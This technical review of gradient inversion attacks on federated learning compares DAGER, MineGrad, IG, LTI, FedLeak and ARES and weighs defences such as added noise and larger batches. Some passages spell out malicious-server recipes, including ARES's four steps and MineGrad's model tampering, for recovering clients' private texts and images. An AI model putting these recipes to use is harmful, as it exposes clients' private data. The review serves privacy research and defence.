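The attack's first pass recovered 51 of 128 film-review sentences held by four clients, and later passes recovered another 49, with no false recoveries. DAGER's condition did not hold, because the batch had up to 2,048 tokens and the model's embeddings had 768 entries. Precision fell to 80 percent for texts of 64 tokens and 67 percent for texts of 96. Every level of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced recovery to zero. The attack also uses the embedding layer's gradient, which clients can withhold by freezing that layer.

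### Low-rank fine-tuning

With LoRA, the rank r of the small added matrices limits how many independent directions the gradient can contain, so DAGER works only if the number of tokens is no greater than r. It scored 94 to 95 percent with a rank of 256, but *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives the usual range as 1 to 64. At a rank of 8, even one ordinary sentence may be too long.

In MineGrad, a malicious server gets around this limit by tampering with the pretrained model before clients download it. The server gives each text position a large, distinctive pattern, so that one token dominates each column of a LoRA gradient. Each layer block can reveal up to r tokens, where r is the LoRA rank. The server assigns different positions to different blocks, so 11 usable blocks with a rank of 8 can reveal up to 88 tokens. It calculates the tokens directly, without a search or a trained decoder.

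### What remains for searches and decoders

DAGER is usually a better choice than gradient matching or a learned decoder for exact gradients from GPT-style models with moderate batches. TIGER's results show that searches are still useful for noisy gradients and for encoders. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) follows LAMP in combining continuous and discrete optimisation, and addresses cases where some gradients are missing or altered.

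Learned decoders may still be useful when gradients are heavily compressed. Reducing gradients to their signs or pruning 99 percent of their entries changes the subspace that DAGER and TIGER rely on, but LTI still recovered around 60 percent of BERT's tokens. Kalikman and colleagues leave compression to future work, and neither they nor Shrikanth and colleagues compared their attacks with a learned decoder. LTI would also have to be much larger to match these attacks on batches. Its last layer already has about 800 million weights for one text and would need 6.4 billion for eight.

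## Large batches, trained models and several local steps

Most results so far come from a single exact gradient computed on a few examples. Deployed systems usually average gradients over more data, start from partly trained weights and let clients take several local steps before sending an update. Sceptics argue that these conditions prevent both gradient matching and learned decoders from recovering the data.

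Guo and colleagues make this case in a 2025 study, revised in January 2026. They recommend that developers avoid sigmoid functions and choose complicated architectures, and that clients use large batches and several local steps and check every model they receive. Clients who do this, they write, can train "without worrying about being attacked by current GIA methods", where GIA means gradient inversion attack. Fan, Wang and colleagues reject that conclusion in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (2025), but they add another reason to doubt the attacks. Many clients start from pretrained weights, and the gradient then responds less to changes in the input, so it gives a search less information.

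### Batch size and resolution

Guo and colleagues took 64 images from each of four datasets and attacked an 18-layer ResNet. Their only attack that searches pixels directly was IG, from 2020, which ran for 24,000 iterations. The table gives IG's PSNR in decibels on the untrained network.

| Batch size | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | 21.4 | 15.8 |
| 32 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 12.3 |
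| 64 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 12.2 |

Returning the average colour for every CIFAR-10 image would score roughly 12 decibels, so by this measure IG recovered almost nothing from the larger CIFAR-10 batches.

Guo and colleagues explain the decline with a theorem. If the matching objective is strongly convex, the error after I iterations satisfies

‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ (1 − μ/(μ + L))^I · ‖x̂₀ − x*‖ + (√(2BCHW(μ + L)) / μ) · κ

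Here x* is the true batch, x̂₀ the starting point and x̂ the result. The batch has B images with C colour channels, height H and width W. The objective's curvature lies between μ and L, and κ limits how far its slope in one round can differ from the average over several rounds. The starting point matters less with each iteration, which leaves the term with κ. That term grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels, so doubling the batch raises it by a factor of about 1.4.

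The theorem does not explain the failures because it assumes a strongly convex objective, which curves upwards everywhere and has exactly one minimum. Real matching objectives can have several. The objective (x² − 4)² from the one-weight example has minima at 2 and −2, and two images with the same label can swap places without changing the gradient. Assuming strong convexity removes this main difficulty. If the objective were strongly convex and had no penalty term, only the true batch would have a mismatch of zero, and gradient descent with a suitable step size would find it at any batch size.

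The bound also does not imply a fall in PSNR. It limits the total distance over all pixels in the batch, while PSNR depends on the average error per pixel. If every pixel is wrong by 0.1, four images have twice the total distance of one image but the same PSNR. For a fixed κ, the bound grows with the square root of BCHW only because the total distance covers more pixel values.

Even the square root comes from a slip in the proof. κ already limits the Euclidean length of a list of slopes, but the proof replaces that length with the sum of the absolute slopes and then converts the sum back, which introduces a factor of √(BCHW). For the list (3, 4), the length is 5 and the sum is 7, and the conversion gives a limit of √2 · 5, or about 7.07. Using the length throughout gives the same bound without the factor. The measured decline is real, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments rather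 than the proof.

### Depth, repeated labels and training

IG did worse on deeper networks. On CIFAR-100, it recovered single images from a 50-layer ResNet less well than batches of 64 from an 18-layer one. If recovery depended only on the number of equations and unknowns, the single images would be easier to recover, since the deeper network has more than twice as many gradient entries and one image has a sixty-fourth as many unknowns as the batch. Guo and colleagues attribute the result to the search getting stuck in local minima. Depth may therefore protect clients only against attackers who use this kind of search.

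Repeated labels also make reconstruction harder, which helps explain why IG did much worse on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. With ten classes, a batch of 32 must contain repeats, while the 64 CIFAR-100 images all had different labels. Guo and colleagues tested this with batches of four CIFAR-10 images. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the first image's own gradient and the gradient of the whole batch.

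| Images that share a label | IG, PSNR | LTI, PSNR | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 21.7 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 14.0 | 12.1 | 0.95 |

When all four images share a label, four copies of the first image would produce a gradient whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is 0.95. IG's objective would be only 0.05 above its minimum, even though three of the four images would be wrong. IG's result without repeats is doubtful because it is identical on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS to its result for a batch size of one. Guo and colleagues may have copied it from there.

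LTI lost even more than IG. One reason may be that its decoder rarely saw four images from the same class during training. If Guo and colleagues drew the training batches at random from the ten classes, only one batch of four in a thousand was like this. An attacker who reads the labels from the gradient could train a decoder specifically for such batches.

IG also did worse against trained networks. Guo and colleagues plotted the gradients of different CIFAR-100 images and found them more alike on a trained network than on an untrained one. They argue that when more images produce nearly the same gradient, a search can settle on more wrong answers. By contrast, Fishing, the malicious-server attack that magnifies one image's gradient, worked better on trained networks. Guo and colleagues suggest that it benefits from the better features a trained network extracts.

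### Several local steps

To simulate a client's local training in FedAvg, an attacker must know the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. Guo and colleagues compared an attacker who simulated with the correct settings, one who used wrong settings, and one who treated the client's whole update as a single gradient. The clients made one, two or five passes over CIFAR-100 images, and the table gives the range of IG's PSNR over these three cases.

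| Client's local batch size | Correct simulation | Wrong settings | No simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5–12.1 | 10.9–12.3 | 11.3–11.5 |
| 8 | 13.0–14.6 | 11.6–12.4 | 10.5–11.5 |
| 16 | 14.5–15.2 | 12.2–13.7 | 11.0–11.6 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that FedAvg itself resists gradient matching. Without simulation, the attack scored about 11 decibels, no better than a plain-coloured image. With correct simulation, it reached at most 15.2 decibels. An SSIM of about 0.5 in the best cases suggests that some structure survived.

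Many servers could realistically simulate a client's local training correctly. Fan and colleagues treat the learning rate and batch size as known to the server under the basic protocol. For a server that simulates the training correctly, larger local batches made the attack easier, probably because larger batches mean fewer steps over the same data. One pass over 16 images takes 16 steps in batches of one, but only one step in a batch of 16. The advice to use larger batches therefore conflicts with the advice to take more local steps when a client has a fixed amount of data.

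The best FedAvg score is also close to the 15.0 decibels that IG reached on a single gradient from 64 CIFAR-100 images. If the clients held a similar number of images, mixing many images provided most of the protection and the extra steps added little. The individual figures may be unreliable, since two entries for wrong settings, at batch sizes of 1 and 16, match on all three quality measures.

Guo and colleagues also list LTI as vulnerable to FedAvg's effects, but report no test of this. In principle, an attacker could train a decoder for FedAvg by running the client's local training on auxiliary data and using the resulting weight changes as inputs. Each training example would then take as much computation as a client's whole round. The number of images is a greater obstacle. A client with 500 small photographs, as in McMahan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, would require a decoder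 with about 1.5 million outputs, and Wu and colleagues never tried to recover more than four images at once.

### Why decoders may cope better with trained networks

LTI performed worse with large batches, high resolution, repeated labels and complicated networks, much as IG did. Guo and colleagues say the exception is the attacked network's state of training. They give no reason, and they contradict the claim in a figure caption, where they write that better training makes LTI worse.

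There is still good reason to expect a learned decoder to do better than gradient matching when different images produce similar gradients. Suppose two images produce the gradients (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01). Their cosine similarity is 0.9998, so if gradient matching reaches the wrong image, the mismatch is only 0.0002 and provides little signal for correcting it. A decoder trained on this network's gradients can learn that the first entry is constant and magnify the second, which identifies the image. This works for both random and fully trained weights, because the attacker trains the decoder on gradients computed with the same weights that the client uses.

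However, a decoder cannot recover information that a trained network's gradient does not contain. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would make it hard for any attacker to tell the two images apart.

### Testing the ranking

Guo and colleagues rank gradient matching as the most practical attack. They consider attacks that use generators or decoders a minimal threat, because these need auxiliary data, a suitable pretrained generator or a sigmoid network. They also dismiss malicious-server attacks as easy to detect, although one such attack recovered 60 of the 64 CIFAR-10 images in a batch by inserting a specially designed linear layer with 1,000 neurons.

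The ranking combines what an attack needs with what it achieves. Guo and colleagues rate the visual quality of both IG and LTI as low, and conclude that gradient matching poses only a limited threat to real systems. It ranks first because anyone can try it, and does not necessarily recover the most data. By their account, a decoder should do better on a trained network with small batches, because training the network harms gradient matching but not the decoder.

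Their main objection to decoders is the need for auxiliary data. Earlier tests weaken this objection, because decoders worked with a few thousand images, and random words were enough to attack a next-token model. But those tests don't show that decoders can handle large batches or FedAvg, so they don't show that decoders pose a greater threat in deployment either.

The evidence on generators is also uneven. GGL failed the test in which noise replaced the gradient. CI-Net, which uses an untrained network as its prior, worked on sigmoid networks but failed with ReLU, tanh and three other activation functions. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the sigmoid being almost linear between −2 and 2, where most of its inputs fell. These failures confirm the doubt about CI-Net's high scores. Other attacks that adjust a generator's weights may not need a sigmoid. Jeon and colleagues tested GIAS, which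 also adjusts them, on a ResNet.

### Searches designed for realistic conditions

Fan and colleagues argue that searches fail because they solve the matching problem badly, not because many different images fit the gradient. They ran iDLG on single images and a small ReLU network. The search ended with noisy images that scored 10 to 11 decibels and had a gradient distance of about 0.15 to 0.2. The true image has a distance of zero, so these noisy images are not solutions. Because the distances look small, such results had encouraged the belief that many noisy images produce the same gradient.

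This shows that those searches stopped too early, but it doesn't prove that the solution is unique. For example, the twin images that Zhu and Blaschko constructed fit the gradient exactly. Fan and colleagues also don't consider the case in which the gradients of several wrong images happen to average to the right value, which matters for large batches.

Fan and colleagues' attack, FedLeak, changes the search by matching only selected entries of the gradient and adding a penalty on the gradient that the trial images produce. It assumes an honest-but-curious server without auxiliary data or batch-normalisation statistics. To make their test conditions realistic, they identified eight factors that affect such attacks and set them to values common in research and industrial software. They report high-fidelity reconstructions under these conditions.

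*ARES*, a paper by other researchers, tests FedLeak. On a four-layer convolutional network and ImageNet photographs, FedLeak scored 19.1 decibels with batches of 32 and 19.0 with batches of 64, while IG scored 11.5 and 10.8. FedLeak therefore extends gradient matching to considerably larger batches, but there is still a limit, as neither method produced anything recognisable with batches of 256. The scores are also erratic. On skin-lesion images, FedLeak's score rose from 15.3 to 22.2 decibels when the batch doubled. Results from a four-layer network are also weak evidence of how FedLeak would perform on a deep one.

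Zhu, Yang and colleagues address attacks' dependence on the model's starting weights. Critics had noted that a client could reduce its risk by joining late, after the model has changed. Pretrained weights make recovery harder even in the first round. In a test on faces, IG scored 18.9 decibels with one common kind of random weights but only 11.2 with pretrained ones, which also gave the highest share of zeros in the gradient. Zhu, Yang and colleagues developed a two-stage attack that improved greatly on IG for single images, but they describe it only as competitive with earlier attacks for larger batches and several local steps.

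They also argue that a server may have reason to see individual updates, because without them it can't easily detect clients that send poisoned or random gradients to damage the model. A federation that hides updates with secure aggregation needs another defence against such clients.

### Low-rank fine-tuning of vision transformers

Clients increasingly fine-tune large pretrained models with LoRA, so they send gradients only for small added matrices. Guo and colleagues adjusted a generator's weights to attack a vision transformer trained this way. They conclude that attackers can breach the privacy of low-resolution images but not high-resolution ones.

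Their PSNR values hardly support this distinction. With one image per gradient, the attack scored 14.0 decibels on CIFAR-10, 12.4 on ImageNet and only 10.3 on small faces, although they count the faces among the successes. The LPIPS scores support the distinction better, at 0.08 for CIFAR-10 and 0.34 for ImageNet. But 14 decibels corresponds to a typical error of a fifth of the brightness range, so even the best result is far from an accurate copy.

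In November 2026, Badiya and colleagues recovered much better pictures by having the server prescribe trainable position markers in every layer. Their starting attack, GIAS, improved from 9.0 to 20.8 decibels on photographs of cars and from 11.7 to 19.5 on faces. Reducing the rank of the LoRA matrices, which also reduces the number of gradient entries, did little to protect the clients. At rank 16, the markers still added 10.7 decibels on CIFAR-10.

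Larger batches and local training did help protect the images. With four images per gradient, GIAS with the markers scored 21.0 decibels, but at 16 and 32 images the markers improved the score only slightly. Badiya and colleagues also gave each client 16 images and had it take two to eight local steps. The markers raised GIAS from about 11 decibels to between 13.1 and 13.6. GradViT, a matching attack designed for vision transformers, scored about 14 without markers, although GIAS with the markers had a better LPIPS. As in the tests by Guo and colleagues, it is unclear how much of the drop in quality came from the local steps and how much from mixing 16 images.

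Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 also reduced the SSIM of GIAS with the markers, from 0.79 to 0.31, and a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced it to 0.03. Limiting the gradient's length without adding noise only reduced it to 0.77.

### Closed-form attacks on large batches

The strongest results on large batches come from attacks that use neither a search through gradients nor a decoder. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack subtracts each recovered input from the gradient to expose others. They tested it on eight datasets in September 2026. For five of these datasets, the table gives the share of inputs that an honest-but-curious server recovered from one gradient.

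| Data | 64 inputs | 128 inputs | 256 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 95% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 67% | 22% |
| Phone motion sensors | 100% | 48% | 12% |
| Handwritten digits | 48% | 2% | 0.2% |

The process can start only if some neuron responds to exactly one input in the batch. If each neuron had an independent one-half chance of responding to each of 100 inputs, the probability that a given neuron responded to exactly one would be about 10⁻²⁸. Real neurons respond less evenly, and some have weights that point away from the average image, so they respond only to unusual pictures. Those pictures are exposed first, and removing them from the sums can leave other neurons with only one input.

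The process stops when every remaining neuron mixes at least two unknown inputs. In one batch of 256, it recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive passes, then stopped with a total of 61. This limit can set in abruptly, as the sharp fall between 128 and 256 inputs in the table shows. As with SEER, people with unusual data face the greatest risk.

The attack needs a fully connected first layer with ReLU. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested it on a two-layer network with random weights and 1,000 neurons in the first layer. They leave convolutional first layers and FedAvg to future work. The results matter most for tables of measurements, such as patient records, where a fully connected first layer is a natural choice. The experiments used 64-bit arithmetic. Gradients with less precision or added noise would make the divisions less exact, and errors in each subtraction would carry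 into later ones.

A malicious server can recover more inputs by changing only the biases so that more neurons each respond to only a few inputs. Using one auxiliary batch to set the biases, this attack recovered all 512 inputs from the motion-sensor data and 99 percent of CIFAR-10 batches of 350.

*ARES*, from March 2026, extends such attacks to convolutional networks, but also requires a malicious server. The attack has four steps:

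1. The server gives the first convolutional layer random weights and makes later convolutions pass their inputs on unchanged.
2. It gives all neurons in a fully connected layer the same weights but different biases, so that different images cross different thresholds.
3. From the returned gradient, it separates the images' activations, which are the numbers that enter the fully connected layer.
4. It reconstructs each image from its activations.

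The activations alone may not determine the image, because ReLU has removed all negative values. *ARES* fills the gap with the discrete cosine transform. Most photographs need only a few large coefficients in this description, so the attack looks for a short list of coefficients α that explains the activations h:

minimise over α the sum ‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μAα − μb‖₂

The matrix A combines the cosine transform with the first layer's weights, b is the bias, and μ here is a scale factor that approximates the effect of ReLU. The term ‖α‖₁ sums the absolute values of the coefficients and favours lists with many zeros. This is still an optimisation problem, but it is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one.

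The most relevant comparison for learned decoders is with Scale-MIA, the attack by Shi and colleagues. Both attacks separate activations in a tampered network, but Scale-MIA uses a trained decoder to turn them into images. The table gives the mean PSNR on CIFAR-10.

| Images in the batch | Scale-MIA | *ARES* |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 28.5 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 28.5 | 90.5 |
| 128 | 28.3 | 85.0 |
| 256 | 27.1 | 37.1 |

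At 90 decibels, the images are effectively exact. A server that can choose the weights can therefore use a general fact about photographs instead of the auxiliary data and the decoder, and get much better results. The scores probably drop at 256 images because more images share a threshold and remain mixed. The theoretical guarantee is far weaker than these scores. *ARES* converts a squared error of 0.25 into 54 decibels, which is correct only for pixel values from 0 to 255. But the attack assumes inputs scaled to a variance of 1, so this error is a quarter of the image's variance.

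*ARES* also reports results for FedAvg with local batches of eight. The server divides the total weight change by the learning rate and the number of local passes, and treats the result as the gradient throughout local training. On skin-lesion images and the convolutional network, this gave about twice the PSNR of an earlier malicious-server attack. Both test networks had only four layers, and the attack relies on a fully connected layer with ReLU inside the model. A client that inspected the weights would also find convolutions that do nothing and a layer of identical neurons. Carletti and colleagues did not test their client-side checks on *ARES*.
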